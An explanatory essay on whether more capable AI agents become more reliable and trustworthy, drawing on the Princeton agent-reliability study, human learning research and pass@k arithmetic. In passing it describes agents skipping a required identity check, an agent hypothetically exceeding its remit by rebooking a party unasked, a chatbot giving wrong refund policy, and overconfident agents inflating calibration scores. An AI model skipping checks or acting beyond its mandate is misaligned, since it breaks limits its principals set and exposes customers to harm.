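# Does a more capable AI system become more reliable and trustworthy?

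## What capability, reliability and trustworthiness mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, write software and carry out office work have become much more skilled within a few years, and many people expect them to become more dependable too. This expectation comes from experience with people. A new clerk at an airline's refund desk makes mistakes, hears about them from a supervisor or an angry customer, and makes fewer the next month. After a year the clerk can handle harder cases and handles the easy ones the same way every time, and few employers would think of these as separate achievements.

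Written out as an argument, the expectation runs:

1. In people, skill and steadiness rise together, through practice and correction.
2. Training an AI system is like human practice and correction.
3. So an AI system's steadiness will rise with its skill.

The claim about people is a matter for psychology, while judging the claim that training resembles practice takes some knowledge of how developers make AI systems. Even if both claims are true, they show only that a system will be steady, which doesn't make it trustworthy. A perfectly steady airline clerk, for example, may still be someone the airline shouldn't leave alone with the cash.

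### One refund desk, three terms

Suppose the airline replaces the clerk with an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent looks up the booking, applies the fare rules and pays out the money. In a trial of 100 requests, it settles 60 correctly. That figure describes its capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report capability as an average score on a fixed set of test tasks, called a benchmark.

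An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about the same order five times under identical conditions and gets three approvals and two refusals. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every request has the same average as one that always succeeds on the same 60 requests out of 100 and always fails on the other 40. A company using the agent can live with fixed failures, because it can learn which cases they are and send them to staff. If any request might fail, it has to check them all. The paper defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its probability of success. This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Averaged over the tasks, the agent with fixed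 failures scores 1 and the agent with a 60% chance on every request scores 0.04.

Consistency is one part of reliability, which is how dependably a system performs. A reliable refund agent also gives the same answer when a customer rewords the request, and still works when the booking database starts listing the price before the departure time. Its stated confidence helps predict when it will be wrong, and its failures do limited damage, such as misfiling a form rather than cancelling a family's holiday. Rabanser and colleagues group these requirements under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, categories they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

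Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. On that definition, a higher success rate under the same conditions is higher reliability. The Princeton group sets this definition aside because nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent or what range of requests it will meet. They also built their metrics so that better accuracy would not raise them automatically. In *New Paper*, their post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. Their definition therefore explains part of their finding that reliability has improved far less than accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stays closer to the engineers' definition but limits the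 claim to named users under named conditions, with the uncertainty stated. An airline with years of call records could make such a claim about its own refund desk, but it could not base one on a public benchmark.

A system can also be consistently wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. If the chatbot had given every bereaved customer the same reply, it would have been consistent but wrong each time. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The airline had suggested, in effect, that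 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

Besides being reliable, a trustworthy system does what people asked of it, stays within the limits they set, and reports truthfully, including when nobody checks. In one of the Princeton examples, an airline agent falls just short of this. It must verify each caller's identity, but when a caller volunteers a booking reference, it skips the check. It changes the booking correctly, and the caller turns out to be the account holder. An agent that took this shortcut on every such call would be accurate and consistent until a stranger guessed a reference. Rabanser and colleagues count the skipped check as a breach, under safety, so their idea of reliability includes some of what trustworthiness requires. They avoid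 the word "trustworthiness" because AI researchers often use it to cover fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy too. The refund desk needs only the narrower sense given above.

### Relying on a thing and trusting someone

Philosophers drew a similar distinction for people before it was applied to software. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food can still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guards. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Many later philosophers credit Baier with the idea that broken trust is always betrayal, but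 *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that her phrase was "betrayed, or at least let down". The milder phrase suits machines better, since letting someone down seems to require less of a mind than betraying them does.

Baier's babysitter example fits agents best. The babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. Even if she is competent and means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way because she took on more than the parents entrusted to her. The refund agent would do the same if it refunded one ticket as the customer asked and then, without being asked, moved the rest of the party to a better flight.

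Management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) take a compatible view in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but no employee will risk bringing any. Predictability may also come from outside controls. If the payment software blocks every refund above $500, the agent's perfect record on that limit results from the block and doesn't show the airline what the agent would do without it.

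Mayer and colleagues argue that trust rests on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain, so a company may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts. Consistency alone is not enough, since people can be consistently selfish. In their view, each of the three can vary without the others. A brilliant and upright mentor with no attachment to a junior colleague may report mistakes the colleague has confessed, for the company's benefit, while a kind but ignorant mentor may do harm by telling the wrong person.

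Of the items on that list, capability corresponds only to ability. The other two are harder to apply to AI, because the model covers parties whom people perceive as acting with volition, and whether software has wants of any kind is an open question. The airline can leave that question open, because what it needs to know is about behaviour, namely whether the agent keeps to the request and the limits when no one is looking. The Princeton group concedes that its own metrics don't settle this, since an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

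### How developers make a language model

These agents run on language models, programs that produce text a piece at a time. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as good replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a problem, grade its attempts and shift the weights towards whatever scored well.

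During training, a model's attempt at a task can run to thousands of steps. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained that the basic method uses one grade at the end as the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from a long task until it has produced a complete answer.

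After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A customer who corrects the refund agent may change the rest of that conversation, but the agent uses the same weights with the next customer, until the developer trains the model again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes this the main contrast it draws between models and people, who build up knowledge from experience. Patel gave it as a reason to doubt that today's models can do ordinary human work, in a June 2025 essay quoted in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful that the gap will close, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

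An agent is a language model run in a loop. A program called the scaffold passes the model's output to tools, such as a booking system, returns their results to the model, and repeats this until the job ends. The model usually generates each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different steps. Outcomes still varied when Rabanser and colleagues set that randomness to zero on the models that allowed it, and they attributed the remaining variation to causes such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

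Reinforcement learning resembles human practice in that the model attempts a task, is graded and is adjusted. The improved weights can then be given to every copy of the model at once, which is impossible with human training. Sutskever sees some likeness between pre-training and both childhood learning and evolution, but doubts that pre-training has a human counterpart. He imagines one student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and another who does well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. He says models are like the first student, only more so. If he is right, training makes models very skilled at the tasks they practise but gives them much less of the general competence that makes a person reliable on unfamiliar ones.

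### What "implies" can mean

The claim that capability implies reliability can mean that capability guarantees reliability, that the two usually occur together, or that gains in capability cause gains in reliability. Each meaning requires different evidence.

A single counterexample disproves the claim that greater capability guarantees greater reliability, but the guarantee holds at the limit, since a system that always succeeds is always consistent. The Princeton group grants this, and their formula also gives a minimum for imperfect systems. With an average success rate of *a*, consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The guarantee is therefore very weak for middling systems, though it becomes strong as they approach perfection. It covers only the tasks in the test, and it doesn't limit how much harm the remaining 1% of attempts can do. Rabanser,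 Kapoor and Narayanan would treat reliability as a separate problem until systems reached 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in unsupervised high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that.

Some tasks cannot reach that limit. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that each task has a reliability ceiling, set by how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. If a caller with two bookings asks for "my refund", even a skilled agent can't tell from the request which booking the caller means, although a good agent would ask.

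The claim that capability and reliability usually go together allows for exceptions, and the early evidence is mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often on repeated runs, on every benchmark except a medical one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared how often models could answer a question under at least one wording with how often they answered it under every wording. The gap tended to widen for middling models and narrow again for the strongest. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models started out knowing more, but their accuracy fell faster over the course of a long answer. Rankings can also change with task length. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, came fifth or sixth of ten on short tasks and third or fourth on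 very long ones. That study measures reliability by success on very long tasks, which is closer to stamina than to consistency.

The hardest claim to establish is that capability causes reliability. Developers change a model's size, data and reinforcement learning all at once, so capability and reliability could rise together because developers trained for both. If capability itself produces reliability, forecasters can use the trend in benchmark scores to predict both, but if both come from deliberate training, reliability will improve only where someone works on it.

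The expectation that reliability follows from scale (larger models, more data and more computing power) appears mostly in the work of its critics. Majumdar says the field trains models as though enough scale would make them perfectly reliable, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calls scaling the dominant approach to the problem before listing its limits. Both may oversimplify what the people doing the scaling believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton group, treat reliability as separate from capability, so that it has to be measured and worked on in its own right.

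Sutskever thinks much depends on what developers train for. As early as 2023, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, he named reliability as possibly the hardest challenge for the field. By 2025 he suspected that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks partly to do well on benchmarks, so that scores improve more than usefulness does. Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. The Princeton results partly fit this picture. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had worked on calibration, though they cannot confirm it without access to the companies' training. They leave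 open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve every part of reliability together, or whether each part will need its own painstaking work.

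## How practice and correction make people dependable

The hope that AI systems will become more consistent as they become more skilled draws on the idea that people become more consistent with skill, which psychologists have been testing since the 1890s. The evidence is good for tasks that people repeat thousands of times under the same conditions. It is much weaker for work such as medicine, where the right answer changes over the years and people may never learn that they gave a wrong one.

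### The law of practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known summary of how practice speeds people up. Their power law of practice is

T = A × N^−b

where T is the time a task takes, N is the number of times the person has done it, A is the time for the first attempt, and b sets how steeply the time falls. According to Logan (1992), in *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, b varies between 0.25 and 1 in real data and is usually below 1.

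Suppose a new refund clerk takes 10 minutes over the first request, and b is 0.32. Each doubling of practice then cuts the time by a fifth, so the second request takes 8 minutes, the fourth 6.4 and the eighth 5.1. The hundredth takes 2.3 minutes, the thousandth 1.1 and the ten-thousandth about half a minute. The clerk gets nearly 8 minutes faster over the first hundred requests, but only 34 seconds faster over the 9,000 requests after the thousandth.

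People keep improving long after they can do a task "perfectly", as Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) point out in *Learning by Chunking*. Their example is an experiment with ten buttons and ten lights, which can show 1,023 patterns. Performance was still improving along the power law of practice after 75,000 trials. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, trace a more famous case to a 1950s study of ten women who made cigars on factory machines. Even those who had made more than ten million cigars were still getting very slightly faster.

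Newell and Rosenbloom fitted their curve to 15 experiments, each averaged over all participants, and it fitted better than an exponential curve in all 15. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort examined individual learners in 17 sets of data and found that the exponential curve fitted most of them better. On an exponential curve, each repetition closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a person's present time and their best possible time.

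Averaging people's learning curves hides their individual shapes because people learn at different rates. If one clerk halves the remaining gap to their best time every 10 requests and another does so every 200, their average time falls quickly at first, while both are improving, and then slowly, when only the second has much left to gain. The averaged curve has the long tail of a power curve, although neither clerk's own curve has one. Using it to predict the faster clerk's progress would suggest that gains continue well after they have nearly stopped.

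Neither curve allows for a slow start. Three of the same researchers later worked with Nathan Evans to add one. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) found that an exponential curve with an initial delay did best in a clear majority of the experiments. People also have slumps over longer periods. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* followed one simple assembly task for a long time and traced a slump to a mismatch between the person's level of skill and the surroundings in which they had to use it. It treats the power law as only a first approximation.

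These curves describe speed, and a fast clerk need not be dependable. Logan studied the spread of people's times as well as the average. His theory predicts that the average and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, fall along power curves with the same exponent, and his own 12 sets of data mostly confirmed its predictions. If the clerk's times at first varied by about 2.5 minutes either way, they would vary by about 34 seconds at the hundredth request. The slowest requests speed up along with the typical ones, so a manager can plan around this clerk much more easily. The spread is still a quarter of the average, though, so the clerk is no steadier in proportion.

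Fewer studies count errors. In one that did, 16 people traced a shape they could see only in a mirror, and each person's errors also fell with practice, roughly along an exponential curve.

### Automatic skill and the slips that remain

Beginners work from rules they can state. The psychologist John Anderson (1982) proposed that practice turns this knowledge into procedures by merging several steps into one and building the facts into the steps, so that the person no longer has to recall them. He estimated that reasonable proficiency in any significant mental skill takes at least 100 hours.

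Logan explains the same change through memory. A child who adds 6 and 3 by counting stores the answer each time. When the problem comes up again, the child starts counting while also recalling the stored answers, and responds with whichever result comes first. As more answers are stored, the first result is likely to come faster, and its time varies less. The gains shrink because extremely fast times are hard to beat. Eventually recall always finishes before counting, and the skill is automatic.

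Automatic skill frees attention for other things, which leads to errors of its own. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished slips and lapses, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly or forgets a step, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. People who kept diaries of their slips for him reported that most happened in familiar places, during routine tasks, while they were thinking about something else. For example, a driver who means to stop at the pharmacy on the way home may follow the usual route out of habit and arrive without the medicine. A learner who is still thinking about every turn is less likely to do this.

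Correcting a slip also differs from correcting a mistake. The driver already knew about the pharmacy, so telling them about it adds nothing. A note on the dashboard would help more.

Engineers needed numbers for such errors because people operate reactors and aircraft. Simon French, of Manchester Business School, recounts that human reliability analysis began in the 1960s by treating people like any other component that might fail. Swain and Guttmann wrote what became the standard reference, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They put the chance of misreading a digital display at about 1 in 1,000 and a dial at about 3 in 1,000. An operator working through a long written procedure skips any given step about once in 100 times, or 3 times in 1,000 if the procedure has boxes to tick.

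The handbook gives novices and experienced staff the same error rate for routine step-by-step work at a comfortable pace. Under moderately high stress both make more errors, and novices make about twice as many as experienced staff. This suggests that experience matters most under stress, and that in ordinary conditions a control room is dependable in large part because of tick boxes, labels and colleagues who check the work.

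Those colleagues are fallible too. A routine checker misses an error about one time in ten, and people who work together tend to miss the same things. Swain and Guttmann grade this dependence on a five-point scale from none to complete. Suppose two operators, each working alone, would overlook a warning once in 100 times. If they were independent, both would overlook it once in 10,000 times. At the "high" level of dependence, once the first operator has missed the warning, the second misses it with probability (1 + 0.01)/2, or about one half. Both then overlook it about once in 200 times, which is only half the risk with one operator.

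The handbook's figures are rough and come partly from experiments on artificial tasks and from expert opinion. Its abstract recommends them for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. Still, about 1 error per 1,000 simple steps is a useful order-of-magnitude estimate for trained people whose work others have arranged well.

### Experience without improvement

Medicine should be a good place to see experience improve performance, since doctors train for years and then practise for decades. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, searched the literature from 1966 to June 2004 for studies that measured doctors' knowledge or quality of care and recorded their age or years in practice. They found 59 articles with 62 sets of results.

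| Link between more years in practice and performance | Sets of results |
|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 (52%) |
| Worse on some measures, no link on others | 13 (21%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| No link | 13 (21%) |
| Better on some measures, no link on others | 1 (2%) |
| Better on every measure | 1 (2%) |

All 12 studies of doctors' knowledge found that it fell with years in practice. More experienced doctors followed accepted standards less closely in 15 of 24 studies of diagnosis, screening and prevention, and in 14 of 19 studies of treatment. Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients. The strongest covered 39,007 people hospitalized with heart attacks and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. After adjusting for the severity of patients' illness, the hospital, and the doctor's specialty and caseload, it found that mortality was 0.5% higher for each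 year since the doctor had left medical school. The standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Most of the review's evidence compares older doctors with younger ones, who trained later and learned different things, so it doesn't show that individual doctors get worse. Choudhry and colleagues didn't estimate the average size of the effect, because the studies measured too many different things. Many of the measures record whether doctors follow current guidelines, which tests how up to date they are more than how good their judgement is. For example, one survey found doctors under 40 more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in some that trials had discredited, probably because the older doctors had correctly learned what was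 accepted before the evidence changed.

Patients were unlikely to tell older doctors that their treatments were outdated. Robert Fletcher, one of the review's authors and a retired internist, told American Medical News (2005) that an older physician can easily feel he is doing the right thing, because patients like his experience and confidence. A patient who recovers slowly on an outdated drug still thanks the doctor, with no way of knowing that a newer drug would have worked better.

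Perhaps the doctors had plenty of experience but too little practice of the right kind. The psychologist Anders Ericsson (2006) distinguished experience from deliberate practice, meaning repeated work, with feedback, on tasks designed to improve particular weaknesses. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that differences in deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance in games such as chess, about a fifth in music and sport, 4 or 5% in education, and 1% or less in the professions.

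Those percentages describe differences between people, so they don't show how much practice improves any one person. A violinist who stopped practising would soon play worse. Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted activities outside his definition of deliberate practice, and it included few studies of professions. Still, across the fields they studied, Macnamara and her colleagues found that practice mattered most in predictable activities such as running, and least in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air.

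Experts can also give different answers to the same question. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how much work 60 programming tasks would take. The professionals made their estimates over three months and saw six of the tasks twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. They were not random, since the correlation between them was 0.7, but a task estimated at 100 hours on one occasion could easily have been estimated at 170 on another. The sample is small, but it shows that years of professional work had not made these people as consistent as Logan's subjects became on simple laboratory tasks.

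### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who could size up a burning building within seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on the errors people make when they trust their first impressions. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), is subtitled *A Failure to Disagree* because they found that they agreed on most questions about intuitive judgment.

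Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible signs reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses meet both conditions in much of their work. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters work in environments that are too irregular, so more years of practice can't help them much. A regular environment may still involve luck, as poker does, if the odds are stable enough to learn.

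Prompt and clear feedback can mislead too. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and every success strengthened his confidence.

Kahneman and Klein considered a person's confidence a poor guide to how reliable their judgment is, and advised looking at the environment and the person's history of feedback instead. They also noted that professionals are often skilled in some parts of a job but not others, and may not know which parts they are skilled in.

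A refund clerk works with regular fare rules but gets quick feedback on only one kind of error. A customer who is wrongly refused will complain the same day, while one who gets $100 too much will probably keep quiet. After a year the clerk may be very good at avoiding wrongful refusals but no better than on the first day at avoiding overpayments. An audit would correct this only if the clerk got the results while the cases were still fresh.

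### What makes human correction work

Telling people how they have done doesn't always help. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance from decades of experiments. The average effect was a moderate improvement, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Feedback tended to work less well when it drew people's attention from the task to themselves. Correction has the best chance of making somebody more dependable under the conditions below.

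1. The correction lasts. A clerk who learns on Monday that bereavement fares need approval still knows it on Friday, and need not hear it again from each customer, whereas an AI agent with fixed weights starts the next conversation as it started the last. People do forget, and quick gains in training can be deceptive. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that common ideas about how and when to practise are incomplete at best, because methods that speed up improvement during a training session can leave people worse off later. Spacing practice out and mixing different tasks together feels slower and tends to last longer.

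2. It spreads to similar cases. A good clerk who has wrongly refused one widow will treat the next widower differently without a separate lesson. Richard Schmidt explained such transfer by saying that people learn something like a general rule that covers a range of situations. He found that people who had practised in varied circumstances did better in the long run than people who had practised in one, most clearly when the circumstances were new, although later work has questioned how general this is. The spread has limits in people too, as Kahneman and Klein's point about patchy expertise implies.

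3. The learner knows the goal. "You shouldn't have refunded that one" could mean that the fare was non-refundable, that the form was missing or that the customer was lying. A clerk who understands what the airline wants from its refund desk can usually work out which, and can ask if not. In Kluger and DeNisi's account, feedback acts by showing people a gap between what they did and a standard they are trying to meet, so it has little to act on if the learner does not share the standard.

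4. Mistakes carry a personal cost. The clerk may face an angry customer, an awkward talk with a supervisor or, in the end, the loss of the job, and so has reasons to take care when nobody has given a specific instruction. The evidence for this condition is more mixed than for the others. Reviewing the research on accountability in 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify how they reached a decision to someone whose views they don't know. If they do know those views, they often just go along with them. A heavy penalty may also teach people to hide mistakes, which is why the United States has let pilots report their own errors in confidence since the 1970s, with some protection from punishment. A cost makes people more dependable when it leads them to prevent errors, or at least to own up to them.

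## Average success, consistent success, and whether newer models have both

An AI agent with fixed weights starts each attempt without memory of earlier ones, so a tester can give it the same request a hundred times and count how often it succeeds. An airline can't test a human clerk this way, because the clerk would remember the request, and judging the clerk's consistency takes weeks of observation. Researchers now have enough of these counts for AI agents to compare older models with newer ones.

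### One success in four, or four out of four

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of completing a particular task in a single attempt. Its pass@1 on that task is *p*, and its chance of failing is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times running with probability (1 − *p*)^k. In every other case it succeeds at least once, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that it succeeds on all *k* attempts is

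pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999 and a pass^4 of 0.9^4 = 0.66. Its developer could truthfully report that it almost never fails a task four times in a row, or that when four customers bring it the same task, at least one of them gets a wrong answer about a third of the time.

Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer with automatic tests can let an agent write four versions of a function and keep one that passes, so 0.9999 is close to her actual chance of success. The refund desk pays out on the first attempt, so the 0.66 applies. More attempts widen the gap: over eight, the same agent's pass@8 is practically 1 and its pass^8 is 0.43. The success rates of the steps in a long task multiply in the same way.

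| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in four (pass@4) | Four out of four (pass^4) | Princeton consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average success rate across a benchmark's tasks doesn't determine pass@4 or pass^4. The two refund agents both average 60%. The one with fixed failures has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of exactly 0.60, because repeating a request never changes the result. The one with a 60% chance on every request has a pass@4 of 0.97 and a pass^4 of 0.13. All other agents with the same average fall between these two. A forecaster who knows only that a model averages 60% therefore can't tell whether it would serve four customers in a row correctly on 13% of requests or on 60%.

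### The Princeton consistency score

The Princeton group derived its consistency formula from the variance of the results. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance over many attempts at one task is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)^2

which the group then averages over a benchmark's tasks.

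The score also tells you how often two attempts at the same task have the same result. The probability is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals one half plus half the score. The refund agent with a 60% chance of success on every request scores 0.04, so two of its attempts agree 52% of the time, hardly more often than two coin tosses. At a score of 0.64, two attempts agree 82% of the time.

An agent that fails every attempt at every task scores 1 for consistency. The designers accepted this, but it makes weak and strong models awkward to compare. An agent that improves from a 10% chance of success on each task to a 50% chance becomes far more useful, but its score falls from 0.64 to 0. If it then reaches 90%, its score returns to 0.64.

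The researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate it from a few runs. With five runs per task, a task can score only 1 (all five agree), 0.36 (four against one) or 0.04 (three against two). Small samples also make agents look steadier than they are. The agent with a true 60% chance on every request would average about 0.23 over five runs, well above its true score of 0.04, because on some requests four or all five runs would agree by luck.

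The group's first published version had a different fault. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, its formula divided a sample variance, which is adjusted slightly upward for small samples, by a maximum without that adjustment. For any task with mixed results, the ratio was therefore greater than 1 and the score was negative, so the program raised it to 0. A task with four successes in five attempts counted as completely inconsistent. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

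### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied this score and eleven others to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over a span of 24 months. The older models include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. Its airline tasks are close to the refund desk, since the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

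Each agent attempted each task five times. To vary the conditions, the researchers had another model reword every request in five ways, made the agent's tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A separate language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how much harm a breach could do.

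Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that the customer service tasks in τ-bench have a more regular structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out that task difficulty or the way they ran the test explains the difference.

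Reliability improved unevenly across the four dimensions:

- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents often failed on a repeat of a task they had just solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used for one and the same task varied widely, above all on GAIA.
- **Robustness** was already near its maximum for tool failures and changed data formats. Rewording the request did more damage, although the latest models were modestly better at coping with it.
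- **Predictability** has two parts. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks the agent will get right than to those it will get wrong, generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not, and some of the newest models were worse at it.
- **Safety** improved, in the sense that newer models broke the rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach for all models.

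The finding on discrimination matters to anyone who wants an agent to handle the easy cases and staff to handle the rest. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every request and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which requests to pass to staff.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but the smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Princeton University's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs differ more. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were more reliable than those that don't, though here too accuracy improved more than reliability.

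### How far reliability really lags

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on comparing two scales that start at different points. An agent that solves nothing gets 0% for accuracy, but it would be hard to score near 0 for reliability, since all 15 agents scored at least 0.84 for robustness. In the tracker's overall table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference is smaller when measured as distance from a perfect score. Between the least reliable agent and the most reliable one, the shortfall in reliability drops by a bit more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the shortfall in accuracy drops by about two thirds, from 83 points to 25.

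Accuracy and overall reliability also rise together more closely than the headline suggests. Their correlation across the 15 agents is about 0.92, and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. Taken alone, this would support the view that capability and reliability usually go together, but four of the rows show why the correlation needs a closer look.

| Accuracy | Lowest consistency possible at that accuracy | Consistency of results | Consistency in order of actions | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
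|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 50.3% | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 74.6% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Much of the correlation comes from predictability, which the group scores by the squared gap between stated confidence and result. If an agent always claims complete certainty, the squared gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability and calibration scores both equal its accuracy. Such an overconfident agent therefore scores better on both as it becomes more capable, even if it gets no better at judging when it will fail.

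The most accurate of the 15 agents looks rather like this, with an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80 and a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Only one other agent scored as badly on discrimination, and it solved 28% of its tasks. The agent in the third row is less accurate but has a calibration score of 0.93, which it could not have reached by being accurate and overconfident. So some of the progress in calibration is probably real, and some may come from getting more answers right.

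The consistency formula, by contrast, tends to raise the scores of weak agents. The agent that solves 16.7% of its tasks scores 0.80 for consistency of results, largely because it usually fails, while the agent that solves half scores 0.55. An agent with accuracy that low can't score below 0.44, but one that solves half its tasks can score almost 0. The weakest agent is also the least consistent of the 15 in both the kinds of action it takes and their order.

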